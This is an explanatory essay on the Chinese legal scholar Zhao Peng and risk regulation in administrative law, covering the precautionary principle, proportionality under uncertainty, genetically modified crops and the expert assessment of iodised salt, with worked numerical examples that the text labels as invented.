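# Zhao Peng on administrative law and technological risk

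## Who is Zhao Peng, and why is risk a problem for administrative law?

Zhao Peng (赵鹏) is a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) in Beijing. His field is administrative law, which sets out what government agencies may do to people and firms and how courts can check them. Within that field, he studies risk regulation, which is governments' use of licences, standards, bans, warnings and disclosure rules to try to reduce possible harm in advance. He writes in Chinese, largely about food, medicines and new technology. Much of his work concerns how an official can act lawfully against a harm that science has not yet confirmed.

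In 1986 the German sociologist Ulrich Beck introduced the term "risk society" for a society whose main dangers come from its own industry and technology. Zhang Qingxiong (2021), in *反思现代风险社会中的危与机*, an essay on Beck's idea, attributes the problem to a mismatch between how wealth grows and how the accompanying risks grow. These risks pose a practical difficulty for lawyers because the harm can be much harder to see than that of a collapsed wall. A pesticide residue, for example, may have no visible cause or victim for twenty years.

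### Career and writings

Zhao earned all his law degrees at CUPL, finishing the doctorate in 2009, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Introducing New Blogger Peng Zhao* (2015). The Center is Harvard Law School's institute for health law and bioethics. By 2015 he was an associate professor and deputy head of a CUPL institute that studies government under law. He had also served on the Ministry of Health's expert panel for revising the Food Safety Law, the statute he writes about most, and on an expert commission for the National Health and Family Planning Commission, according to the Center's profile *Peng Zhao*. He also advised the Ministry of Science and Technology on rules for laboratory animals.

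He spent the academic year 2015–2016 at Harvard, studying American food and drug law, health law and bioethics. A health law workshop run by the Harvard professor I. Glenn Cohen, together with the Center's events, drew him towards the regulation of research on human subjects. Back in China he began a state-funded project on the oversight of life sciences research. (He is a different person from the toxicologist in Peking University School of Public Health's *赵鹏*, who shares his name and also works on food safety.)

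His main articles up to 2015, with the English titles and dates that the Petrie-Flom Center gives, and his later work run as follows:

- 2010: "Freedom and Security in Risk Society", on the rise of risk regulation and its challenge to the traditional principles of administrative law; "Risk, Uncertainty and Precautionary Principle"; and a study of China's risk rules based on inspections by the national legislature's Standing Committee.
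- 2011: "Risk Regulation: Chinese-Style Dilemma and Their Solutions"; and "Knowledge and Legitimacy", in the Administrative Law Review (2011).
- 2012: an article on the purpose of food safety standards, with the new national standard for raw milk as its case.
- 2014: two case studies, one on the risk assessment of iodised salt and one on genetically modified organisms.
- 2015: an article on food and drug safety as matters of "people's standard of living" and "public safety".
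- 2019: an article on punitive damages, the extra sums a court awards to punish a wrongdoer.
- 2022: articles that carry the approach to the ethics of technology.

### Why not wait for the lawsuit?

Private law lets victims sue for compensation, and the prospect of paying it makes manufacturers more careful. Zhao (2019), in *惩罚性赔偿的行政法反思* ("Reflection on Punitive Damages from the Perspective of Administrative Law"), explains why this protects the public poorly. Plaintiffs have to prove fault, damage and a causal link, which is expensive and may fail. If they win, they are compensated only for their loss, so most people with a sound claim never sue.

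Fu Weigang (2012), in *对公共风险的政府规制* ("Government Regulation of Public Risks"), lists the assumptions behind a system of private suits. The loss must be calculable and the injurer able to pay it. The injurer's conduct must clearly have caused the harm, both sides must be easy to identify, and the whole process must cost little. Fu uses the example of car exhaust. Epidemiologists can show that exhaust makes people ill, but a patient with asthma can't show which of a million cars caused it, and is probably a driver too. Liu Shuilin (2014), in *风险社会大规模损害责任法的范式重构*, similarly argues that liability law needs harm that is definite, limited and foreseeable, and that large-scale harms, including those that build up slowly, meet none of these conditions.

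None of this makes lawsuits useless. Fu borrows a set of tests from the American economist Steven Shavell for choosing between a suit afterwards and a rule beforehand. The rule does better when:

- the harm is too complex or dispersed for anyone to have a reason to sue;
- the injurer could not pay;
- the harm appears in statistics but nobody can trace it to an individual case;
- the same information about costs and benefits applies to many cases at once.

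However, if accidents are rare, a court that sits only when one happens costs less to run than an inspectorate that works every day.

Fu also argues, less convincingly, that makers of products such as vaccines and electricity should not bear the whole cost of accidents, because everyone benefits from these products and liability would raise their prices. But liability is supposed to make prices include the cost of accidents, as Fu acknowledges when discussing the economics. The difficulty of proof is a much stronger reason for regulating in advance.

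Zhao calls Chinese regulation "heavy but not strong" (重而不强) because it kept many outdated controls while its capacity to supervise a market economy lagged behind. Enforcement budgets are small, and local officials whose superiors judge them on economic growth have reason to be lenient with local firms. Lawmakers responded by giving private people a financial incentive to enforce the rules. Under the Food Safety Law, for example, a buyer can claim ten times the price of food that fails the safety standard.

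As a result, professional claimants targeted large supermarkets, which are easy to sue and care about their reputation, often over harmless labelling flaws. In 2015 the legislature had to expressly exclude claims over such flaws. Zhao argues that these suits arose because private claimants answer to no one and sue wherever it is profitable, whereas an agency can overlook a trivial breach and must answer to its political superiors for how it directs its effort.

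Courts can also get the technical question wrong. Zhao recounts a Beijing case in which a buyer sued for compensation over food that allegedly breached the safety standard and also reported the food to the regulator. The civil court awarded compensation. The regulator concluded that the food met the standard, and when the buyer sued the regulator, the court upheld its decision. The appeal court in the first case then corrected the award.

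Zhao's preference for regulators depends on how technical the question is. For food, he leans towards leaving the decision with the agency and letting victims sue to make the agency respond, without adding punitive damages. For insider trading and intellectual property infringement, he would let victims claim directly, since the issues are narrower and judges are at no disadvantage in deciding them.

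Handing a problem to an agency does not supply the missing knowledge, however. If nobody can prove, even twenty years later, that a residue caused a plaintiff's illness, an official cannot prove it when the agency has to decide. The official also works under different legal constraints.

### Danger, risk and uncertainty

Public lawyers in the German tradition, which has influenced Chinese scholars, separate danger from risk. A danger is a harm that experience shows is sufficiently likely, such as a cracked boiler bursting. A risk is a possible harm whose likelihood or cause is still uncertain, such as the long-term effect of a new additive. Zhao uses the same distinction when he writes that regulators make rules in advance against both danger in the abstract and risks that carry only a possibility of harm.

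His example is the limit on pesticide residues. Regulators set it with a wide safety margin, so food that exceeds it usually causes no immediate harm, and harm appears only after people have eaten such food for a long time. The agency can fine the producer before anyone falls ill.

Many writers on risk use the word in a second, numerical sense. Song Hualin (2025), in *论风险分级分类规制的法治化*, a study of how agencies grade risks, describes risk as roughly the total harm multiplied by the probability of that harm within a given period. The result is the expected loss:

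expected loss = probability × harm

Take an invented example in which ten million people eat a food additive that gives each of them a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an illness costing 500,000 yuan. The additive then causes about 100 illnesses a year, an expected loss of 50 million yuan. By this measure, a ban is worth having only if it costs industry and consumers less than 50 million yuan a year.

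Now suppose the toxicologists can say only that the chance is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is then between 5 million and 500 million yuan, so the 80-million-yuan ban could cost far more than the loss it prevents, or far less. Averaging the two probabilities doesn't settle the question, because the answer depends on which average is used. The ordinary average gives an expected loss of about 250 million yuan, which justifies the ban. The geometric average, which is the natural midpoint when estimates differ by factors of ten, gives 50 million, which doesn't. The evidence does not favour either method. If the scientists can't even give a range, the expected loss can't be calculated.

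The legal scholar Yokouchi (2016) distinguishes scientific uncertainty in the strict sense from mere chance in *依法控制“科学的不确定性”带来的环境风险*, a paper on environmental risk. A coin toss is unpredictable but has a known probability, whereas scientific uncertainty means that science can't establish the probability or the size of the harm.

### What an official must show

Administrative law ordinarily requires an official who restricts what someone may do to have statutory authority, establish the facts, choose a proportionate measure, and make a decision that a court can review. These requirements are strictest for administrative penalties. Li Honglei, in *论我国行政处罚制度的完善*, credits China's Administrative Penalty Law of 1996 with settling which level of legislation may create which penalty, and with including hearings in Chinese legislation for the first time. Article 4 of that law, as it stood when Zhao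 wrote in 2019, required a penalty to be based on the facts and to match the seriousness of the offence.

According to Zhao, an agency can generally punish a producer only when the product plainly breaches a statute or a binding technical standard. Without a clear legal basis, the agency should hold back, because people must be able to foresee how the state will use its power. But a legislature can't list hazards that nobody has yet identified, so it writes in general terms and leaves agencies to fill in the details. Tan Binglin's study of environmental penalties, *环境行政处罚规制功能之补强* (2018), defends such open-ended terms because they give agencies room for judgment. Food law already works much like this. The statute forbids food that fails the safety standard, and the agency writes the standard. The official's authority still comes from the statute, but producers can no longer tell from the statute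 alone what is forbidden.

Jin Zining (2014), in *风险规制时代的授权与裁量*, sees official discretion growing as a result. Jin uses an American case about the Environmental Protection Agency to describe two ways in which courts have tried to contain it. Courts can ask whether the legislature's instruction to the agency was intelligible, or whether the agency used its discretion reasonably. Jin treats the two as substitutes and thinks either one works only if it reflects how risk regulation is done in practice.

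Whether a food sample breaches a residue standard is a question of fact that an inspector can settle by measurement, but judging whether the standard is set at the right level requires a forecast. So does deciding whether to build a hazardous plant near a town, an example Chen Yuefeng examines in *风险行政的行为法构造*. Chen makes risk assessment the basic procedure for finding the facts in such cases, and would have officials sort the findings into danger, risk and residual risk, which people have to live with. In individual cases, Chen would reverse the burden of proof.

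Tan would let agencies that impose environmental penalties reason by analogy, rely on estimates and apply a lower standard of proof. But fining someone on the basis of an estimate is more serious than refusing them a permit on that basis, because the fine punishes them for a harm that may not exist, while the refusal denies them an opportunity. Zhao's pesticide example avoids this problem because the agency deals with the uncertainty when it writes the standard, and the inspector has to prove only that the standard was breached.

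**Proportionality** requires a restriction to suit its purpose, go no further than necessary and do no more harm than good. Weighing harm against good requires at least a rough estimate of each. Yokouchi concludes that when scientists can't quantify the risk, officials struggle to strike a balance at all, or have no evidence that the balance they struck is fair. The invented ban above has this problem because its cost is known to be 80 million yuan but its benefit could be almost anything.

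As Zhao describes it, the specialist agency usually decides first, and a court reviews the decision afterwards if there is a dispute. A judge can easily check whether an inspector measured a residue correctly, but judging whether a limit set under uncertainty is too strict is much harder, because the judge knows no more than the agency and usually less. Yokouchi describes the common response, which is to regulate how officials reach the decision. They must gather information, assess the risk, consult experts and the public, and revisit the measure when new evidence arrives, and a court can check whether they did so.

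Yokouchi also recognizes that a court that looks only at procedure gives up the protection of proportionality, which guards constitutional rights even against decisions that a democratic majority has properly made. Political supervision remains, and Zhao relies on it when he contrasts agencies with private claimants, because agencies answer to Party committees, people's congresses and higher authorities. But by his own account, local officials are slow to enforce because these same superiors are attached to growth figures.

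## When may government act before the science is settled?

Zhao contrasts an agency's usual duty to establish the facts before acting with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty alone does not bar protective action and may sometimes require it. In *风险预防原则的结构化阐释* ("A Structured Interpretation of the Precautionary Principle", 2021), Su Yu, a legal scholar at the People's Public Security University of China, draws on Zhao's article about the principle.

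### What triggers precaution

The precautionary principle began in environmental law. According to Zhao, it originally required state and society to take measures against possible damage even without scientific evidence that human activity would cause it. Zhao also discusses an early and demanding version, the United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature. Under the Charter, people who propose an activity that could do irreparable damage to nature must show that its benefits outweigh the damage. If nobody fully understands the possible harm, the activity should not go ahead.

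Zhao also quotes a passage from the European Commission's policy paper on precaution that limits precautionary measures. Song takes the passage from Zhao's article. It says that a measure must be able to achieve the appropriate level of protection, and must not be out of proportion to that level or aim to remove risk completely, which is rarely possible.

Later writers distinguish a weak version of the principle from a strong one. Under the weak version, as Su describes it, the legislature authorises an agency to act before scientists fully understand a risk, and the agency usually chooses fairly mild measures. Under the strong version, the agency can ban an activity unless the people who want to carry it out prove it is harmless.

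Neither version should apply to every imaginable harm, because then anyone who could imagine a disaster could justify a ban. Su reserves precaution for threats to important interests such as life, health or national security, and notes that legal texts often use the phrase "serious or irreversible" damage. For lesser harms, liability after the event is enough. In *新时代我国环境法风险预防原则的制度建构*, Li Changfeng (2024) argues for putting the principle into China's environmental code, and adds that the harm must be likely enough to raise "reasonable suspicion".

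Su tries to fit the competing versions into a single structure with four elements: the anticipated harm, the uncertainty about it, the precautionary measure and the mechanism of proof. Four rules follow from how these elements relate to each other:

- Positive authorisation: a regulator may restrict or ban an activity that could do significant harm, even without firm knowledge of cause and effect.
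- Overall proportionality: if the regulator can estimate the probability accurately, the measure should be milder the less likely and less serious the harm is.
- Minimax: if the regulator can't estimate the probability, it should choose the measure with the smallest total of regulatory burden and anticipated harm, until better information arrives.
- Reverse proof: the people who run the activity, and others with a stake in it, may at any time try to prove that it poses no perceptible risk, and ask for lighter rules.

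Positive authorisation is close to Zhao's starting point. Su's other rules concern what the agency should do with the power once it has it.

### Proportionality when the odds are unknown

In another invented example, one million people regularly eat a food additive. Toxicologists suspect that it causes an illness, but can only estimate each eater's yearly risk at between zero and 1 in 1,000. Each case costs 200,000 yuan, so the yearly loss could be between zero and 200 million yuan. The agency can require a warning label, lower the permitted limit or ban the additive. The last two columns of the table show the cost of each measure plus the cost of the illness it fails to prevent.

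| Measure | Cost per year | Share of illness prevented | Total if the additive is harmless | Total if the chance is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0 | 200 million |
| Warning label | 5 million | 40% | 5 million | 125 million |
| Lower limit | 20 million | 80% | 20 million | 60 million |
| Ban | 70 million | 100% | 70 million | 70 million |

The first test of proportionality is suitability. None of these measures protects anyone if the additive is harmless, so the agency can show only that a measure would reduce the illness if the additive causes it. Almost any restriction on a suspect substance passes that test, which leaves the requirement of reasonable suspicion as the main check on unfounded restrictions at this step.

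The agency must then show that the measure is necessary, meaning that no milder one would work equally well. The table assumes that a lower limit prevents 80% of the illness. In practice, toxicologists may not know whether the illness depends on the dose, and if it doesn't, a lower limit may achieve nothing. Su points out that regulators who can't trace the chain of causes will block more of it than proves necessary, which leaves an "excess burden" on the public. In Su's view, a court can only check from the record that the agency made the most reasonable judgment that the knowledge of the time allowed. It can't require the excess burden to be close to zero.

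Finally, the benefit has to justify the burden. Lowering the limit is better than doing nothing only if the chance of illness is above 1 in 8,000, and the toxicologists can't say whether it is. But rejecting the ban doesn't require knowing the chance. Even at 1 in 1,000, the ban's total is higher than the lower limit's, and the gap widens as the chance falls. So the balancing test can rule out some measures even when the science is too uncertain to identify the best one.

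To choose among the rest, Su would look at the worst case, meaning the harm that would follow directly if nobody intervened. For a serious traffic accident, this includes the injuries and the blocked road, but not a passer-by's heart attack. In the additive example, the minimax rule selects the lower limit because its worst total, 60 million yuan, is the smallest.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that this rule suits much beyond fields such as national security. He argues that it tends to overstate the danger, that the response can itself do harm, and that gathering information is sometimes better. Su replies that one person's profit from a risky activity doesn't justify irreversible injury to someone else, and that an agency can keep gathering information while the measure is in force.

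Despite that reply, the rule still depends on the worst figure anyone puts forward. Suppose one toxicologist argues that the chance could be as high as 1 in 500. The worst total for the lower limit then rises to 100 million yuan, and the rule selects the ban. Su also cites the theorist Jon Elster, who argues that some worst cases, such as nuclear war, are infinitely bad, so their expected harm is infinite however unlikely they are. On that reasoning, no finite cost of preventing them is too high. The minimax rule therefore needs a check on who may set the worst case and on what evidence.

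### Who has to prove what

Under strong precaution, an opponent or regulator need only show that available data make harm reasonably conceivable. The burden then shifts to the producer, who must dispel that suspicion almost beyond reasonable doubt. Su accepts that many firms will fail to do so, and regards this caution as the purpose of the principle.

Sunstein objects that hardly anyone could meet such a burden, so society would lose the benefits of the banned activities. Noah Sachs, another American legal scholar, defends the strong version because it gives firms a reason to study their own products. A firm that wants a licence has to pay for the research, and the government checks the research before the product reaches the market.

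How realistic this is depends on what the firm has to prove. Suppose the additive's producer spends a year following 3,000 people who eat it, and none of them falls ill. Statisticians could then say with 95% confidence that the chance of illness is below about 1 in 1,000, assuming that the illness has no other cause and would appear within the year. With 24,000 people and no cases, the upper limit falls to about 1 in 8,000. No study can bring it down to zero, so a producer can succeed only if it has to prove that the risk is below a stated level, rather than that the additive is completely safe.

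Su's version of reverse proof allows this, because a producer who shows that the harm is smaller or less likely can ask for a milder measure. At a ceiling of 1 in 8,000, the worst total is 25 million yuan for the lower limit and 20 million for the warning label, so the agency should replace the limit with the label. If a study of 60,000 eaters found no cases, the agency should drop the label too. Su wants such adjustments to be a general legal duty. People who would face heavier burdens or greater risks from a change should have a say in it and a legal remedy.

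Chinese law has no general mechanism of this kind, but Su finds parts of one. Under the Drug Administration Law of 2019, the holder of a conditional approval must finish the required research on time. If the holder doesn't, or can't show that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, the regulator must act and can go as far as cancelling the registration. Port authorities that cut off a dangerous-goods operator's electricity must restore it promptly once the operator has removed the hazard.

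Moving the burden of proof also changes which mistakes an agency makes. Vecchione (2011), reviewing the statistics behind the precautionary principle, warns that a policy designed to avoid one type of error can endanger the public by making other errors more likely. For example, if the suspect additive is a preservative, an agency determined never to approve a harmful substance may cause more food poisoning by rejecting it.

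### Food law and grading by risk

Lu (2016), in *Critical Thinking about the Precautionary Principle in China's Food Safety Law*, regards the 2015 revision of that law as a breakthrough because it gave the principle a legal basis in food regulation. Lu also warns that careless precaution creates new risks, and examines three safeguards: independent scientific institutes, proportionate measures, and the rules on who bears the burden of proof when a product needs authorisation.

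Much of the law's daily effect comes from grading businesses by risk. Article 109 requires regulators to decide what to inspect, how and how often based on risk monitoring and assessment. The food regulator's 2016 trial rules apply this requirement through a scoring system. Inspectors score a business partly on fixed features, such as food type and recipe complexity, and partly on changeable ones, such as how well it controls production. The total score places the business in one of four grades, from A to D, and regulators visit riskier businesses more often.

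Song would extend this approach across risk regulation, based on proportionality. High-risk activities would need licences or be banned, while businesses carrying out low-risk ones would largely regulate themselves and only have to file documents or disclose information. The Animal Epidemic Prevention Law already works this way. For the mildest class of disease, local governments organise prevention and treatment. For the intermediate class, they can isolate or cull animals as needed, and for the most serious, they seal off the infected area.

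Grades are meant to guide how inspectors spend their time, and Song stresses that they don't directly determine the outcome of an individual case. But two judgments that Su describes suggest that an official who fills in a scoring table can affect a person's liability without hearing the case. In Zhejiang, a man who processed pork without a licence on premises of less than 100 square metres argued that he ran a small workshop, a category with its own conditions. He lost because the category covers only traditional, low-risk foods, and the national scoring table rates processed meat as medium or high risk. In Fujian, a winery that had made substandard rice wine asked for a reduced penalty, partly because its product was low-risk. The table put rice wine one grade above the lowest, and the courts refused.

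Grading is also hardest where precaution matters most. The invented additive belongs in the lowest grade if its chance of harm is zero and perhaps in the highest if that chance is 1 in 1,000. Song also acknowledges that firms may attend only to what the score measures, and that low-risk businesses that nobody inspects may grow careless, until small risks add up to a large one.

### Genetically modified crops

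China had been arguing about genetically modified organisms (GMOs) for years when Zhao published his case study of them in 2014. National regulations sort agricultural GMOs into four grades by the danger they pose to people, animals, plants, microorganisms and the environment, and those on the official list must carry a label. To sell seed for a main crop, a company legally needs both a safety certificate and approval for production and commercial use.

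Beyleveld and Li write in *Inclusive Governance over Agricultural Biotechnology* that Chinese farmers took up a genetically modified cotton in the late 1990s, when bollworm was destroying the crop. Nobody opposed it, and China had no biosafety rules for it yet. China then built a regulatory system modelled mainly on the American one and allowed farmers to grow other modified plants, including tomatoes, sweet peppers and papaya.

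On 22 October 2009 the Ministry of Agriculture's biosafety committee issued certificates for one genetically modified maize and two kinds of insect-resistant rice. The rice breeders announced that hundreds of millions of Chinese people would be eating modified food within a few years. An outcry followed, much of it online. Yuan Longping, known as the father of hybrid rice, urged caution because some effects might appear only after several generations. The biodiversity specialist Xue Dayuan feared that the new genes could spread to other plants or create a "super weed". More than a hundred humanities scholars petitioned against commercial planting and complained that China lacked strict risk assessment and a fair, open procedure for deciding. Supporters, most of them biotechnologists, insisted that the technology was precise and safe, and accused their opponents of ignorance.

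Much of this dispute concerned the burden of proof. Supporters relied on "substantial equivalence", the American presumption that a modified crop is as safe as a conventional one unless someone shows otherwise. Opponents wanted the European presumption that it is unsafe until shown to be safe. Xiao Xianjing and Lu Qunfeng report that the botanist Jiang Gaoming attacked equivalence at a 2010 forum in Beijing. Jiang argued that experience with ordinary breeding is no guide, because genetic modification crosses the boundary between species and makes likely an event that never happens in nature.

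These objections don't all deserve the same weight. The spread of genes to other plants is a specific mechanism that scientists can study, so it is a good candidate for reasonable suspicion. Yuan's point about later generations is true of any new crop, and no trial of reasonable length could answer it. It is a better argument for monitoring after release than for a ban.

By 2017 the government had still not approved any genetically modified staple crop for commercial planting, although China imported modified soybeans and maize. Beyleveld and Li sum up the policy as "permitting to eat but not allowing to plant". Gao Jianxun's *转基因作物产业化之风险预防研究* (2018) reports that China imported 95.54 million tonnes of soybeans in 2017, most of them modified, and that the state spent more than 20 billion yuan on modification research over the preceding decade. The policy makes some sense if the main danger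 is to the environment, since beans crushed for oil don't spread pollen, but much less as a response to fears about eating modified food, which had driven much of the protest.

Gao finds Chinese regulation excessive in some respects and insufficient in others. In an earlier article, *论转基因产业化的风险预防原则*, Gao (2017) proposes precaution as the guiding principle, with substantial equivalence as a method of assessment within it. Xia Zhihong is far stricter about gene-edited crops in *粮食基因编辑潜在风险的法律防范*. Xia dismisses labels, which show how a food was made but not that it is safe, and would bar from the market any product with even the slightest potential to endanger human survival. No producer could prove that a product has no such potential, and the Commission text that Zhao quotes rules out zero risk as an aim.

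### Does precaution give any guidance?

Refusing to plant the rice also has drawbacks, because its breeders designed it to resist insects and raise yields, and China is short of farmland. A well-known objection to the precautionary principle is that when planting and not planting might both cause serious harm, a rule against anything that might cause serious harm forbids both and gives no guidance.

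Su's structure offers a good reply because it compares the options instead of examining only one. Su counts the protection people lose through a restriction as part of that restriction's burden. For example, a nuclear power station may be dangerous, but in a region desperately short of electricity, refusing to build it also puts important interests at risk. The agency then chooses the option with the least bad total. This provides guidance but gives up the strong version's simple presumption against risky activities. The resulting test looks much like cost-benefit analysis with pessimistic estimates.

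The American philosopher Daniel Steel nonetheless gives a reason to keep a distinct principle. As Shimizu explains in *歴史的偏りの矯正としての予防原則* ("The Precautionary Principle as a Correction of Historical Bias"), Steel sees precaution as a remedy for a historical bias in environmental policy, and a more effective one than cost-benefit analysis. His argument depends on whether that bias existed, and a bias in past environmental policy wouldn't prove that food regulators share it.

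Jin takes another approach in *科技不确定性与风险预防原则的制度化*, using a dispute over planned subway lines near Peking University that threatened to disturb sensitive instruments with their vibrations. Jin thinks people who propose putting precaution into law tend to forget how little anyone knows at the time. In Jin's view, the people concerned should decide together and share the risk now, then keep learning and adjust the decision later. This works best when a decision can be undone. The government can lift a ban on planting the following season, but it may be unable to recall a gene that has spread to wild plants. That difference is a reason to lean towards delay, though a weaker one if delay itself causes lasting harm, such as hunger.

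Other Chinese scholars worry more about the opposite mistake. Huang Wenyi (2024), in *论预防型法治*, finds that more than 120 of China's 300 laws have chapters or clauses expressly on prevention, and calls for controls on preventive powers to stop officials from abusing them. Song Hualin and Zou Zhi (2024), in *可接受风险理念下行政规制的法律改革*, warn that excessive prevention in fields such as public health and the environment can cost more than it saves, restrict individual rights and hold back the economy. They call this the "pan-security trap". An agency could fall into it with the invented additive by moving from the lower limit to a ban, which costs another 50 million yuan a year and prevents, at most, another 40 million yuan of illness.

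Song observes that policymakers tend to prefer the strictest option. Su fears that officials who may be blamed for a false alarm will not use their powers, and wants reasonable exemptions from liability for those who act early. Both can be right, because whether officials overreact or wait depends on whether they expect to be blamed for a disaster or for a false alarm.

Song and Zou would have regulation stop once risk falls to an "acceptable" level. Scientists can estimate whether a product meets that level, but they can't derive the level itself from their data. Song cites Zhao's 2018 book *风险社会的行政法回应* on this point. In it, Zhao treats disputes over what level is acceptable as conflicts between groups with different values, which rational analysis can rarely settle.

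## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable, experts or the public?

If scientists can't derive an acceptable level of risk from their data, an agency that sets one needs another justification for it. Zhao addressed this problem in a 2011 article in the Administrative Law Review, "Knowledge and Legitimacy: Theory of Rule of Administrative Law in Risk Society". Legitimacy means the reasons people have to accept a binding decision, beyond the fact that a statute authorises it.

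### What expertise can justify

This argument about knowledge and legitimacy is reconstructed from positions Zhao takes in his other work. Knowledge justifies an agency's findings of fact, which is why Zhao prefers regulators to civil courts on technical questions. But it doesn't justify the level of risk the agency accepts, because that choice depends on values. The law therefore has to make the agency answer for the choice, and Zhao's other writings suggest political supervision, limits on precaution and clear rules as ways to do so.

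Agencies often claim more for science than this. Cheng Xiezhong's study of peer review in American regulation, *美国规制决策中的同行评审* (2014), explains why. Legislators can rely on having won an election and judges on their authority to settle disputes, but an agency has to give reasons, and scientific reasons are the hardest for outsiders to challenge. Cheng thinks many agencies use science to disguise decisions they made on other grounds. *Expertise as Justification* (2016), a working paper on the European Union, describes a similar paradox, in which decision-makers keep invoking expertise even though its power to legitimate decisions about risk is admittedly limited.

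The dispute is usually framed as science against democracy, which also leaves out the agency. *Risk Regulation and Administrative Constitutionalism* (2007) criticises this framing for ignoring the central roles of public administration and law. Someone has to choose the experts, write their questions and turn their answers into a rule, and in China a ministry usually does this.

### Iodised salt

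In 2014, Zhao did a case study of the official assessment of iodised salt. Salt is a good test because nearly everyone eats it, and because either too little or too much iodine can damage the thyroid, the gland that uses iodine to make hormones.

China once had one of the world's worst iodine shortages. In the 1970s nearly 35 million people had goitre, a swollen thyroid, according to *中国居民补碘指南* (2018), a guide to iodine supplements by a committee of Chinese specialists. Another 250,000 had cretinism, a severe disability caused by a lack of iodine early in life. Salt iodisation in the worst-affected areas reduced these numbers, and in the mid-1990s the government extended it to almost the whole country. By 2000 China had largely met its goal of eliminating iodine-deficiency diseases.

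Some people then began to worry about getting too much iodine. In December 2009 Beijing's health authority acknowledged, in *Scientific iodine supplementation for preventing iodine deficiency disorders*, that iodised salt had become a public concern. People on the coast suspected that they already got plenty of iodine from seafood. There was also some medical evidence from Teng Weiping's team, which had followed 3,761 residents of three areas for five years. New cases of autoimmune thyroid disease appeared in 0.2% of people where iodine was slightly short, 1.0% where it was more than adequate and 1.3% where it was excessive. Three areas are a limited basis for a national conclusion, since they may differ in other ways, but the finding was specific enough to deserve an answer.

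The Ministry of Health asked the national expert committee on food safety risk assessment to examine the question. The committee's assessment dates from July 2010, according to a note by Japan's Food Safety Commission (2010). The committee concluded that iodised salt had not led to excessive iodine intake and that deficiency was the greater risk. Cheng reports that the committee put the benefits of iodised salt far above the risks, but that many people didn't accept this and the ministry didn't fully follow the committee's advice.

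The next year, Sui, Li and colleagues (2011) at the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention published *Dietary Iodine Intake in the Chinese Population*. Using data on what 63,323 people ate, they multiplied the amounts of each food, of salt and of drinking water by their iodine content and added up the results for each person. They compared each total with the recommended intake (150 micrograms a day for adults) and the upper limit (1,000 micrograms a day for adults). They then repeated the calculation as if everyone ate plain salt.

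| Iodine in local water | Salt | Below recommended intake | Between the two values | Above upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 150 µg per litre | Iodised | 13.4% | 80.8% | 5.8% |
| Under 150 µg per litre | Plain | 97.6% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 150–300 µg per litre | Iodised | 0% | 89.5% | 10.5% |
| 150–300 µg per litre | Plain | 0% | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| Over 300 µg per litre | Iodised | 0% | 75.1% | 24.9% |
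| Over 300 µg per litre | Plain | 0% | 98.3% | 1.7% |

These figures settle part of the dispute. Where the water is rich in iodine, everyone gets enough iodine with plain salt, and iodised salt only pushes more people over the limit. More than 30 million people lived in such areas in 2005, and government policy already exempted them from iodisation. Coastal residents' worry about seafood also looks weak, because iodine-rich foods such as kelp and laver supplied only 1.6–3.0% of iodine intake.

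### Value judgments inside the calculation

For the rest of the country, the answer depends partly on value judgments. Sui and colleagues conclude that deficiency is the greater risk in low-iodine areas because more people are below the recommended intake than above the upper limit. This treats falling short and exceeding the limit as equally bad. If exceeding the limit is more than 2.3 times as bad, the ranking reverses. Someone could also reasonably give deficiency more weight, since a severe shortage in pregnancy can permanently damage the child's brain, while many thyroid disorders in adults are treatable.

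The case for iodising salt in these areas depends much less on how one weighs excess against shortage. Switching from plain to iodised salt cuts the share of people who get too little iodine by 84.2 percentage points and raises the share above the limit by 4.4. On these figures, a critic would have to think excess about 19 times as bad as shortage to prefer plain salt. The experts therefore have a much stronger case for adding iodine to salt there than for how much to add.

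Even those weights depend on where the thresholds for too little and too much are set. Nutritionists set a recommended intake high enough to cover nearly everyone's needs, so many people who fall below it aren't deficient. Upper limits differ between countries because they include a safety margin. Japan's limit for adults is 2,200 µg, and its Food Safety Commission puts average Japanese intake at about 1,500 µg, which would count as excessive in China.

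The choice of whom to protect is harder to spot. The Chinese reference values that Sui and colleagues used set no upper limit for children under seven, so none of the 3,573 young children in the data could count as having too much iodine. In areas with the most iodine in the water, boys aged two and three who ate iodised salt consumed an average of 537 µg of iodine a day, more than ten times the recommended 50 µg. The published table lists them all in the same column as people with an acceptable intake.

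Averages can also mislead officials into thinking that iodised salt is unnecessary. Among men in low-iodine areas who eat plain salt, 97% get less than 120 µg of iodine a day, but a few very heavy consumers raise the average to 182 µg, which is above the recommendation.

The calculation ignores the iodine that cooking destroys, which can be up to 20% of the iodine in salt, but this assumption is easier to defend than some others. For men in low-iodine areas, a loss that large would reduce average intake from 588 µg to about 507 µg. Ignoring it overstates excess and understates shortage, so it can't explain why iodised salt looked safe.

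The choice of what counts as harm matters more. China's median urinary iodine level, a rough measure of intake, was 246 µg per litre in 2005. Sui and colleagues note that this was above the appropriate level but report that the risk of harm was considered low. Teng's team found more autoimmune disease in an area at 214 µg per litre. If that finding holds generally, some harm begins well below the upper limit, and counting people above the limit misses it. Scientists can investigate whether it holds, but meanwhile somebody has to decide how much weight to give one study of three areas. In *食品安全治理中科學基礎與民主參與的平衡*, Ni, Wang and Cai (2018) distinguish this kind of uncertainty, which is about causes, from uncertainty about concepts, measurements, samples and models.

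The ministry chose to reduce the iodine in salt. Japan's Food Safety Commission records a cut in August 2010, from 20–60 milligrams per kilogram of salt to 20–30. This was probably still a proposal, because Sui and colleagues give the range in force in 2011 as 20–50, and the new national standard took effect only in March 2012. The change reduced the risk of excess, but national monitoring in 2014 found that pregnant women in 19 provinces were getting too little iodine. The ministry had to choose between risking too much iodine and risking too little, and a finding that benefits exceed risks isn't enough to set the dose.

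### Can officials keep assessment apart from management?

A common remedy is to divide the work. Scientists carry out the risk assessment, estimating how likely and how serious a harm is. Officials then handle the risk management, deciding what to do about it. China's food rules broadly follow this division. Under the National Health Commission's *食品安全风险评估管理规定* (2021), assessors identify a hazard, describe the harm it does, estimate people's exposure to it and combine the results into an estimate of the risk.

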